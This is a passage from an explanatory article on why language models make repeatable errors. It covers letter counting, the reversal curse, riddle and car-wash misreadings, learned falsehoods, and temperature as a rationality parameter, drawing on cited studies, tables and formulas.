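| Characters per token | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Length of the token with the letter | – | – | −0.23 | −0.15 |

The number of tokens in a word barely predicts whether a model will miscount a letter in it. How often the letter occurs is a better predictor, followed by the length of the word. The simplest tokenization explanation, that words get harder as they split into more tokens, therefore explains these errors poorly.

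The results don't rule out the explanation based on recalled spellings, because it doesn't predict more errors on words split into more tokens. The letters in a single-token word are hard to count if the model does not know which letters the token contains. This explanation predicts more errors on long tokens, and the correlation for characters per token has the predicted sign, but it is weak, and longer words also tend to have longer tokens. The models received every test word as tokens, so the correlations cannot show how well they would have counted if they had seen the letters.

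The negative correlation between the correct count and accuracy may arise because counting four occurrences is harder than counting one. But a model that habitually answers "1", like the Qwen models that Datta and colleagues tested, would produce the same correlation without counting anything. Uzan and Pinter found that models generally tended to undercount, which fits either explanation. None of the predictors is strong. A correlation of −0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in whether answers are right.

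Tokenization has a clearer role in finding a letter's position. For GPT-4o, the best model in the test, the length of the token containing the letter was the strongest predictor in both position tasks, with correlations of −0.25 and −0.26. Averaged over all models, other properties were at least as strong as predictors. When looking for a letter's last occurrence, weaker models often gave a position that was too late, so some of them did better when the letter was near the end.

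Uzan and Pinter compared the errors of each pair of models and found that the two rarely miscounted letters in the same words. Their errors in finding a letter's last position overlapped much more, except for GPT-4o's. The low overlap in counting errors resembles what Tan and colleagues observed for self-consistent errors in general.

Results on word length give less support to the idea that tokens hardly matter. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on counting all the characters in a string, rather than the occurrences of one letter. Without written reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. Longer words usually take more tokens, so this decline alone doesn't show whether word length or the number of tokens caused the errors.

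The comparison between English words and random strings of the same length is more useful. A token covered about 3.2 characters of an English word but only 1.9 of a random string. Of the 197 comparisons across all the tasks, 172 showed no clear difference between English and random input. Random input was easier in 23 of the other 25. Familiarity with the words should have made English easier, so the smaller tokens in random strings are a plausible reason for the opposite result.

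### Spelling the word out first

Reasoning models, which write a long working text before answering, can work around the missing letters by spelling out the input. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested nine models on ten practical tasks that require attention to characters but little other reasoning. In one, the model reconstructs a text from a keystroke log that includes backspaces. In another, it looks for five stones in a row on a board drawn with text symbols. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers on four of the tasks. The two columns for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, show results for settings that allowed different amounts of reasoning.

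| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes to text | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| Diagonal rows of stones | 30% | 81% | 34% | 94% | 42% | 97% |
| Reading a game map | 79% | 99% | 48% | 98% | 74% | 89% |
| Ciphers | 30% | 43% | 25% | 40% | 14% | 38% |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 reason before answering, unlike V3 and GPT-4. The DeepSeek models make the fairer comparison because they share a base model, while GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in many other ways. R1 often breaks tokens into single characters as it reasons, which takes a lot of text. On the keystroke tasks, it used about 2,100 tokens per answer, compared with 21 for V3. Small models gained less from reasoning, and a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 often did worse than its non-reasoning counterpart. When Hou and colleagues controlled the length of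 its reasoning on a task with DNA and protein sequences, its results peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then declined.

Newer open models need written reasoning less on short words. With four worked examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, the Qwen3.5 models that Larni and colleagues tested gave the right string length 69.8% of the time at 2 billion parameters, 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well with and without reasoning on four of the easier tasks. For Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning raised accuracy at recognising palindromes from 91.9% to 95.5% with no examples in the prompt, but lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6% with four examples.

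Longer texts remain difficult. The best of these models succeeded 6.75% of the time when asked to copy out the characters between two numbered positions in a document of 200 to 500 words.

Counting how often a letter appears in a short word is therefore a poor example of what the best current models cannot do, but the evidence does not establish their exact error rate. SubTokenTest includes GPT-5 but has no plain letter-counting task, and SyntaxBench covers only open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Neither tests the closed flagship models of 2026.

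### Which premises fail

Letter counting violates the assumption that the most likely option is the best one. Qwen2.5-3B gave "1" the highest probability for most words in which the target letter occurred two or three times. Because the answer is a single token, this wrong count is both the greedy answer and the modal answer.

Lowering the temperature makes a model that favors the wrong count less accurate, which should not happen if temperature measures irrationality. If the wrong count has a logit 1 higher than the right one, and we ignore all other answers, the model is right 27% of the time at temperature 1, 12% at temperature 0.5, and never under greedy decoding.

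A respectable overall score can hide a systematic bias. The smallest Qwen3.5 model was 69.75% accurate at recognising palindromes among English words, which looks like moderate noise on a yes-or-no question. But Larni and colleagues found that the model was wrong on 57% of the palindromes and only 3.5% of the other words, because it had a strong tendency to answer "no".

The premise that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones does not help explain these errors. None of the experiments varied the stakes, so they cannot rule out that higher stakes would help, for example by prompting a model to spell the word out. But they do show that accuracy can change greatly while the stakes stay the same. On the shorter strings, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 45.7% when the strings were plain to 96.8% when they had quotation marks. Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on the letter.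 In strings of 80 to 100 separated letters, the model counted z's correctly 61.6% of the time and e's 51.9%.

An evaluator could fit these results by giving each format and each letter its own β, but that drops the assumption that one β covers all questions. β would also then measure how the input was written instead of how strongly the model's choices follow value.

Repetitions are independent when an evaluator resamples one prompt, but not when the evaluator applies a single average error rate to all words. In the second case, a wrong count for "strawberry" makes another wrong count for the same word much more likely than the average suggests.

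## The reversal curse

A language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer the question that runs from B to A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. In their best-known example, GPT-4 correctly identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise when asked who Pfeiffer's son is. The reversal curse may be a stable failure with varying wrong answers, unlike letter miscounts, which are often self-consistent errors.

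### Invented facts and celebrity parents

Outsiders do not know the order in which GPT-4's training text presented facts about real people, so Berglund and colleagues ran their main test on invented people. They had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that pairing these at random kept the new facts from overlapping or conflicting with text the models had already seen. Thirty facts always had the name first and another thirty always had the description first, each in 30 paraphrases. A third group of thirty appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such facts can be reversed.

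The researchers trained GPT-3 further on these sentences and tested it at temperature zero, with ten new phrasings per fact. The table shows the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy.

| The question asks for | Training order matched the question | Training order was the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| The name | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| The description | 50.0% | 0.1% |

The questions in the top row all give a description and ask for a name, so the two scores differ only because of the order of the training sentences. Descriptions score lower partly because long phrases are harder to reproduce exactly. The same collapse occurred in smaller GPT-3 models and in Llama-7b at every training setting tried, and a larger set of 40,000 sentences did not help.

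A score at temperature zero doesn't show whether the correct name was a close second. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random wrong name from the training set. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one, or about 3 in 100,000 for both. Across four model sizes with three runs each, no run showed a statistically significant difference. The correct name was slightly less probable in 11 of the 12 runs, but the runs all used the same thirty facts, so they are not 12 independent pieces of evidence.

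The test on real people is harder to interpret. GPT-4 could name the parents of popular celebrities 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Berglund and colleagues then gave it the parent's name and asked for a child. Because a parent may have other children, they sampled ten answers per pair at temperature 1 and counted a success if any answer named the celebrity. GPT-4 succeeded on 33% of the pairs. Its training may have led it to avoid discussing private individuals, and the prompt allowed it to answer "I don't know". However, Llama-1 models without that kind of training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

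These models are several generations old, and most of the 2026 studies below use small models or artificial text. These studies explain the failure well but do not establish how often a current flagship model fails this way.

### Why the direction matters

Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after "A is", but the reversed question depends on the probability of A after "B is". A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text. Because "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings, one can be likely and the other unlikely without violating the rules of probability. If the model instead held a single table of how likely each pair of A and B was, Bayes' rule would link the two probabilities, and learning one would shift the other.

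Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step on "A is B" probably changes how the network represents A, so that A leads to B. Nothing in that step requires predicting A from B, so the representation of B can stay as it was. The direction comes from the training text, not from a preference built into the training objective. Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues in *Reversal Invariance*, a purely theoretical paper, that reversing the whole body of text would leave the next-token objective the same. A model trained on the reversed text should then be able to predict A from B but not B from A.

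Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, because the network has access to both names when it answers. When Berglund and colleagues put the fact in the prompt along with three worked examples, GPT-3 models of all sizes reversed it 97% to 100% of the time. A model that reasons in writing could use this by first writing "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", but it would have to come up with Tom Cruise's name to do so.

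Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, work the mechanism out exactly for a network with one layer. The input is a person s and a relation r, such as "Bob" and "wife of". The logit of each possible answer x is

z(x) = ½ W(x, s) + ½ W(x, r)

W is a learned table of numbers. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the entry W(Bob, Alice). The reversed question uses W(Alice, Bob) and the entries that link Bob to every other possible wife. Ma and colleagues prove that after training in one direction only, those entries are all equal, so the right name gets the same logit as every wrong one. The proof fixes the network's attention in advance and makes other simplifications, but a one-layer network trained on ten couples learned the predicted pattern.

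### Word order or misunderstanding

A model might also fail because it has not learned that "father" and "son" are inverses. To separate this cause from the effect of word order, Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented people (*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, 2026). For many groups of people, the text stated each relation in both directions, so the models could learn the inverse. For 500 other groups, it stated each relation in only one direction, such as "A is the father of B".

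The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse of the relation in the training sentence but keeps the same order, with A in the question and B as the answer. Under good training conditions, the models answered more than 95% of such questions correctly. They were far less accurate when B was in the question and A was the answer.

Facts about friends served as a control because "friend" is its own inverse, so there is no separate inverse relation to misunderstand. The models did about as badly on reversed questions about friends as on those about fathers and sons. Zhu and colleagues also included facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders, and accuracy on these was nearly the same in either direction. The results suggest that word order is the main cause of the errors. However, they come mostly from single training runs on sentences built from a few templates,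 and Zhu and colleagues did not test the gap between directions in a model pretrained on ordinary text.

The models could apply the inverse relation to new people introduced in the prompt only after training on enough groups of people and enough phrasings. With 10,000 groups, they completed 13.5% of such sentences correctly when the training text used one set of phrasings per group and 95% when it used ten. A model can therefore have learned both a fact and the inverse relation and still fail the reversed question.

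### Remedies

Stating each fact in both orders works, as the job facts show, but ordinary text does not reliably do so. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, observe that the reversal curse persists after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts come up rarely and a few constantly. They trained on every text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but names kept whole. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) looked at the training objective. GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, scored about 80% on a task where Llama scored 0%, and a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

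Ma and colleagues wanted to fix the reversal curse without changing the training objective or showing the model any reversed facts. They added sentences that contain no new information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob" and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. In the one-layer network, these sentences provably make W(Alice, Bob) larger than the entries for the wrong wives. On a Llama model with one billion parameters and 100 randomly matched couples, adding the sentences raised accuracy on reversed questions from zero to nearly 50%.

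The remedy is sensitive to the wording of the sentence and the length of the names. With the plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse, and for about 60% of the questions it copied the name it had just read, as in "The wife of Bob is Bob". Accuracy was close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers but only 10% for names of three tokens.

Masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right, are less prone to the reversal curse. The usual explanation is that their training hides random words and makes the model recover them from the text on both sides. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, find this explanation incomplete. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to recover A from a B on its right, but in the reversed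 question B is to the left of the blank.

In a one-layer model, they show that the word B at position j adds

αᵢⱼ · Y(A, B)

to the logit of A at blank i. Y(A, B) records how strongly B suggests A and does not depend on position. The attention weight αᵢⱼ, which says how much the blank draws on that word, does depend on position. Training on one word order raises Y(A, B), and the other word order can then use it, provided that the blank still gives B enough attention.

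To test this, Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital. When given the capital first and asked for the lowercase letter, the diffusion models were right 34% to 56% of the time, depending on sequence length, while an ordinary left-to-right model was right 0% of the time. Position encoding made a large difference. On sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% when position was mixed into the word's own vector and 99.8% when it was used only to adjust attention by distance. In LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, training on parent-child facts in one order steadily raised the probability of the right name in the reverse order, though that probability stayed below the forward one. The proof covers only one layer, and part of it relies on a statistical assumption about attention that nobody has established for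 practical models.

### One stored fact or two

A model that answers in both directions may not have a single piece of knowledge that it can use either way. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this on facts stated only as "A is B", using two training methods that hide words for the model to predict. On a version of the invented celebrities, one method achieved 86.4% on reversed questions and the other 45.0%, compared with nearly zero for ordinary training. When the researchers never hid A, so the models never had to predict it, reverse accuracy dropped to 0% on all three sets of facts.

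Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the network's internal state just before it answered a forward question with its state just before it answered the reverse, and found the two far apart. They also used a linear classifier to look for a consistent step from a fact to its reverse. In one kind of model, the classifier could not distinguish such pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. In the other, it mostly confused them with pairs of facts about the same A. They conclude that the models store two separate entries, but acknowledge that a linear classifier could have missed a more complicated link. The distance is weaker evidence than the classifier results, because the two states precede different answers and should differ somewhat even if both answers relied on a single stored fact.

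This conclusion is compatible with the shared storage that Jeon and colleagues describe. The diffusion model uses the same entry, Y(A, B), to recover A from B in either word order. Recovering B from A uses a different entry, Y(B, A). Hiding words at random trains both entries, while left-to-right training on "A is B" trains only Y(B, A). On this account, the remedy adds a second fact to the model without making the first one reversible.

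### A stable failure with varying answers

If all candidate names have equal logits, as in the one-layer proof, the model gives a different name on almost every resample. The failure is stable, or nearly so, even though the answers vary. The table applies the earlier bias and variance formula to a reversed question with thirty candidate names and, for comparison, to a two-option question on which the model guesses.

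| Answers when resampled | Right | Bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong name every time | 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Thirty wrong names, equally often | 0% | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Thirty names including the right one, equally often | 3.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Two options, equally often | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Error-incoherence is almost the same in the last three rows, although the model is right half the time in one of them and never in another. An evaluator who looked only at error-incoherence would attribute half of the error to noise in each case and might expect more samples to help. More samples would help on the two-option question, because the right answer turns up within a few draws. But GPT-3 gave the correct name a probability of 3 in 100,000, so it would take about 24,000 draws to have an even chance of seeing that name once.

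The published data are better evidence that the right name was missing from the models' answers than that the wrong answers were scattered. Berglund and colleagues report the probability of the correct name and of a random wrong one, but not which answers were most probable. If all thirty names in the group were about as improbable as the random one, together they would account for only about 0.1% of the probability, so most of it must have gone to other answers. Those could have been names from the other group, which training had taught the models to produce after a description, or they could equally have been mostly a single name.

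Zhu and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 0.8, but they reported only how many were right, not how the wrong ones were distributed. There is no breakdown of the ten GPT-4 draws per question either, and some of the failures may have been a repeated "I don't know". The copying error that Ma and colleagues found shows that a reversed question can also produce one predictable wrong answer. An even scatter of wrong answers is therefore a prediction from a simplified network that still needs checking against resampled answers from a large one.

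### Knowing a fact in one direction

People who can name Tom Cruise's mother can usually also name her son when given her name, so we say they know the fact without specifying a direction. Human recall does depend somewhat on order, since reciting the alphabet backwards is slow, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one in their experiment. A printed phone book is a closer comparison because it lists the name for every number but only lets a reader look up numbers by name.

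In Berglund and colleagues' tests, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. If it had inferred the reversed fact without outputting it, the right name would probably have been at least slightly more likely. They concede that no test can directly rule out such an inference, because language models learn to predict what people would write, not what is true. In the small models that miscounted letters, by contrast, a classifier could often read the right count from their internal activity.

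The noisy-maximisation model ignores the direction of a question. The right name is worth 1 and a wrong name 0 in either direction, so a chooser with a given β should do equally well in both. If the thirty names in a group are the options, GPT-3's 96.7% on name questions in the trained order corresponds to a β of about 6.7. In the opposite order, it scored 0.0%, which is below the 3.3% that a chooser at β = 0 would get by guessing. Pooling the two gives an accuracy of 48% and a β of about 3.3, but a chooser with that β would get about half of the questions right in each direction, unlike GPT-3.

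Fitting a separate β for each direction does not solve the problem, because reversed questions also differ from one another. Berglund and colleagues give GPT-4's score on naming the child as 28% in one place and 33% in another. The 33% counts pairs with at least one success in ten draws, and the 28% is probably the average over single draws, which is how they scored GPT-3.5. If every question had a 28% chance of success on each draw, GPT-4 would have named the child at least once for 96% of the pairs. It did so for only 33%, which on this reading means it answered some reversed questions correctly almost every time and most of them never. The pairs it could reverse may be the ones its training text mentioned in both orders.

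## Consistent misreadings and learned falsehoods

In a consistent misreading, a model answers a different question from the one it was given, each time it is asked. The wrong answer is often the right answer to that other question, so an evaluator can work out what the other question was. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a passage of history and was asked which of two events happened second, the Russian blockade of Azov or the Treaty of Constantinople. It correctly worked out that the blockade came first, but then gave the blockade as its answer. Other models made the same mistake.

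A learned falsehood is a different kind of repeatable error. The model answers the question it was given, but it learned the wrong answer in training.

### A riddle with the trick removed

Famous riddles let an evaluator predict a misreading. In one, the first of three doors leads to a burning room, the second to an assassin, and the third to a lion that has not eaten in three years. The usual answer is the third door, because the lion must have starved. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the riddle so that the first door leads to "a room of nothing" and the lion has gone without food for only three days.

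A solver who follows the new text picks the first door. One who recalls the original picks the third, which now has a hungry lion behind it. Neither version gives any reason to pick the second door, where the assassin is. If the assassin and the lion are equally bad, the Boltzmann model makes the second and third doors equally likely, so a solver who keeps picking the third is making a systematic error rather than a random one.

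Fascendini and colleagues built 30 such pairs and tested nine models on them, with ten replies per riddle at temperature 1 and extended reasoning switched off. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, but a hundred adults scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. When the models got an altered riddle wrong, their explanation involved a trick 90.8% of the time.

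The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The last column of the table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model reproduced almost exactly.

| Model | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Originals recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
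| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

The accuracies are averages, so they don't show how often a particular mistake recurs. Claude Opus 4.6 might have solved about ten of the thirty altered riddles every time and the rest never, or solved each of the thirty about a third of the time.

### How often the same answer comes back

Better evidence of recurrence comes from a question that spread on social media in February 2026, about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They have to drive, because the car must be there. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the person who first posted the question tried it on four AI assistants, and all four answers were to walk.

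In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times with default settings and allowed only "walk" or "drive" as an answer. Five models said "drive" every time, 15 gave mixed answers, and 33 said "walk" every time. Because "walk" was the only wrong answer, any model that was wrong every time made a self-consistent error. A model guessing at random (β = 0) would say "walk" ten times in a row in about one in a thousand tests, so noisy maximisation cannot account for the 33 models that did.

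A misreading can also persist when the answer changes. In an earlier single test, Perplexity's Sonar model correctly answered "drive", but for a reason unrelated to getting the car to the car wash. It argued that producing food for a walker uses more energy than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs, it repeated this argument but concluded "walk".

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured the preference directly from the probabilities of seven open models. Their score for a prompt x is

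s(x) = log P(walk | x) − log P(drive | x)

so a positive score favours walking. Six of the models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question, this time with the car wash 100 metres away. Their average scores ran from 2.2 to 13.8, which correspond to odds of about 9 to 1 and a million to 1. At 9 to 1, the right answer would turn up fairly often in resampling. At a million to 1, it would practically never appear.

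Li and colleagues then varied the distance d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that understood that the car had to be there would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, the two curves had much the same shape:

s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

The shift δ was between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. The need to bring the car therefore counted in favour of driving, but at short distances the preference for walking outweighed it. Six of the seven models switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, output "drive" at 100 metres, but its score also fell with distance. It got the question right because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

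A model can make the opposite mistake and apply a requirement that is absent. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices in which a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removes the hidden requirement and reverses the best answer. They sampled ten models seven times on each version. When the requirement was absent, the models acted as if it applied in 12% to 39% of samples, compared with 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a real requirement, but in 19 of the 100 pairs its most common answer followed a requirement that the edit had removed.

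Some older tests, including *GSM-Symbolic* by Mirzadeh and colleagues, added irrelevant text to mathematics problems to distract models. Li and colleagues found that an irrelevant clause, such as a remark about the colour of the couch's cover, changed the results for the everyday choices by at most 2.3 percentage points. This makes distraction by extra words an unlikely explanation for the car-wash error, but the tasks are too different to show that models are no longer distracted in mathematics.

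Whether a model misreads a question can depend on the surrounding prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question with a set of reasoning instructions called STAR. With these instructions alone, the model answered correctly in all 20 initial trials and all 100 further trials. When the same instructions were part of two longer prompts, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with the first and 6 of 20 with the second. The misreading was therefore absent with the instructions alone, systematic with the first longer prompt and intermittent with the second.

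### The pull toward familiar text

One proposed cause is that a model drifts toward whatever was common in its training text. McCoy and colleagues argue for this generally in *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), and Fascendini and colleagues interpret their riddle results as another example. A riddle found on thousands of web pages appears there with its answer, and an altered version shares nearly all its words, so a model may give the original answer to the altered riddle.

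The recall test supports this explanation. The better a model recalled an original riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The effect on altered versions was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of solving the altered version by 0.76, which would lower a 50% chance to about 43%. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled equally many originals, but Claude scored 34.6% on the altered versions and Gemini scored 86.0%.

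Models sometimes detect the altered condition and then override it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim et al., 2025) describes a puzzle about a pair of rabbits that are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model rejected this as too trivial, assumed the rabbits were temporarily infertile, and solved the well-known problem in which they multiply according to the Fibonacci sequence.

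Jang and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model it was built from, on altered competition problems. To separate overlooking an altered condition from overriding it, they had another language model check whether the early part of each solution reflected the condition. It did in 82% of QwQ's solutions and 76% of Qwen2.5's. But among those solutions, QwQ reached the right answer 49% of the time, compared with 59% for Qwen2.5. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of around seven points, so the difference is suggestive at best.

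Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Recitation over Reasoning* that changing one phrase in an elementary-school problem could reduce the performance of two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, by 60%.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the defence that if almost every question that looks like a riddle contains a trick, then looking for one is sound statistical inference. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the particular question needs a trick. The defence explains why the errors go in one direction, but the answers are still wrong.

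### Falsehoods that were consistent in training

Errors in the training text can also teach a model to repeat a wrong answer. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether it matters if those errors are consistent with one another. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In the random condition, he drew each error separately from many possible ones. In the coherent condition, he used a single false rule to produce the wrong solutions to all problems of a given type.

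Such experiments usually measure pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to a wrong one. A model with 418 million parameters, trained on a larger set of problems, had a pair accuracy of 87.3% with random errors and 49.4% with coherent ones. The model seems to have filtered out the random errors but been unable to tell coherent falsehoods from the truth.

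But pair accuracy exaggerates the first result. Suppose a model merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text and an error can take ten forms. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05, so the correct solution wins every pair, even though the model considers truth and error equally likely overall. Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong solutions that the generator could have produced:

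share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

A model that only copies frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take. The table shows the results for the smaller models.

| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: share | Coherent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
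| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share is only 9 points above an even split, while pair accuracy is 37 points above chance. The smaller models show no preference for correct solutions on the new measure. Their scores below 50% do not show a preference for errors either, because very small models assign some probability to solutions they never saw in training. With coherent errors, the share stays slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions are a little shorter, and shorter texts get higher probabilities.

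In the revised paper, Krestnikov withdraws several claims from the first version, including that a model's preference for the truth grows with the complexity of the false rule. The experiments did not confirm the idea of compression in the title, which remains a motivation. The correct solution also prevailed over one false rule of a different design, at 55.6%, so consistency does not always protect a falsehood. The models are tiny by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones.

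How errors are distributed affects greedy decoding even if the model has no preference for the truth. If the correct answer has half of the probability and the rest is spread over ten errors, greedy decoding picks the correct answer. If a single falsehood has the other half, the two are tied, and a slight advantage for the falsehood makes it the greedy answer every time. With greedy decoding, Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of new problems correctly after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on coherent ones. When coherent false solutions made up 60% of the training text, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and this rose to 90% of pairs when false solutions made up 80% of the text. Tan and colleagues had suggested common misconceptions in training data as a source of self-consistent errors, and this experiment shows on a small scale how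 that could happen.

### When the reading is open to dispute

Some questions allow more than one reading, which makes it unclear whether the model has made an error. In another riddle used by Fascendini and colleagues, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no puzzle to solve. Suppose a model replies ten times out of ten that the horse is called Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday. That answer is odd, but the text doesn't contradict it.

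The original answer key counts all ten replies as wrong, which makes the error entirely systematic. The researchers later added a key that accepts any logically valid solution, including this one, and under that key the ten replies contain no error. Human scores on the original riddles also rose, from 36.7% under the strict key to 50.5% under the permissive one.

Researchers usually try to remove such cases. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles and reworded a puzzle whenever a model found an unintended but valid answer. Jang and colleagues added instructions such as "find the simplest valid solution". Li and colleagues kept 100 of 141 candidate scenarios, requiring, among other conditions, that at least four of five human raters agree on the best action.

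People can disagree about a question that isn't ambiguous. In a survey of 10,000 people that Wunderlich reports, 28.5% chose to walk to the car wash, even though walking leaves the car at home. A better test of ambiguity is whether the wording rules out the model's reading. The word "second" rules out the answer about Azov, and a lion can survive three days without food. However, nothing in the altered cowboy riddle rules out a horse called Sunday.

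Apparent bias in a model's answers can come from the grader. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to their paired scenarios and told it about the hidden requirement, even for versions where the edit had removed that requirement. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those versions as wrong. When it saw only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it made no mistakes. An evaluator who saw only the first set of grades would have attributed the grader's strong, repeatable bias to the models being tested.

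## How repeatable errors distort competence estimates

The best argument for the noisy-maximisation model is that language models already use its formula, the softmax. If a higher temperature simply makes a language model less rational, an evaluator can estimate the rationality parameter β from its answers, predict how it will perform under other conditions, and remove most of its mistakes by taking a vote among several samples. All three can fail when the mistakes are repeatable.

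### Temperature as irrationality

Huang and colleagues tested this argument on GPT-4o mini, using a classic experiment on reasoning about probability. Two boxes hold known numbers of red and blue balls. Somebody picks a box with a known probability, draws a ball and shows its colour, and the model has to say which box it came from. Bayes' rule gives the probability p that it was the left box. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, answering "left" has an expected value of v = 2p − 1. The researchers asked 400 versions of this question 20 times each at three temperatures and fitted

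P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2λv))

where λ is their symbol for β. The estimate was 8.93 at temperature 1, 13.25 at temperature 0.5 and effectively infinite at temperature 0. (An appendix lists values twice as large for the first two, presumably because it reports the whole coefficient of v, which is 2λ.) At λ = 8.93, the chance of naming the wrong box is 2.7% when the probabilities are 60 to 40, and about 1 in 45,000 when they are 80 to 20.

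Random mistakes can be useful when several answers are combined. Of the two fictional stock advisers, the flawless Mia earns 0.5 on average and the erratic John 0.43. A team of Mias still earns 0.5, because nobody can tell from their advice how strong their evidence against buying is. With a team of Johns, the share who buy indicates the strength of the evidence, and somebody who combines their advice perfectly earns 0.51. GPT-4o mini showed a similar pattern on the boxes and on 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions. A higher temperature made single answers less accurate but improved the result of a vote among three or five answers.

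The estimate of λ at temperature 0 is infinite only if the model made no errors on this task. Huang and colleagues attribute the infinite estimate to the model's "perfect determinism" and name complete separation as the statistical cause. Complete separation occurs when a predictor sorts the outcomes without exception, so that a steeper curve always fits better. Determinism alone does not produce this. If the model had chosen the less likely box in one of the 400 versions, even in all 20 repetitions, an infinite λ would have given that answer a probability of zero, and the best fit would have been finite.

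The argument also depends on a premise, which Huang and colleagues state openly, that the logits are proportional to expected utility. Write this as

zᵢ = c · U(i), with c > 0

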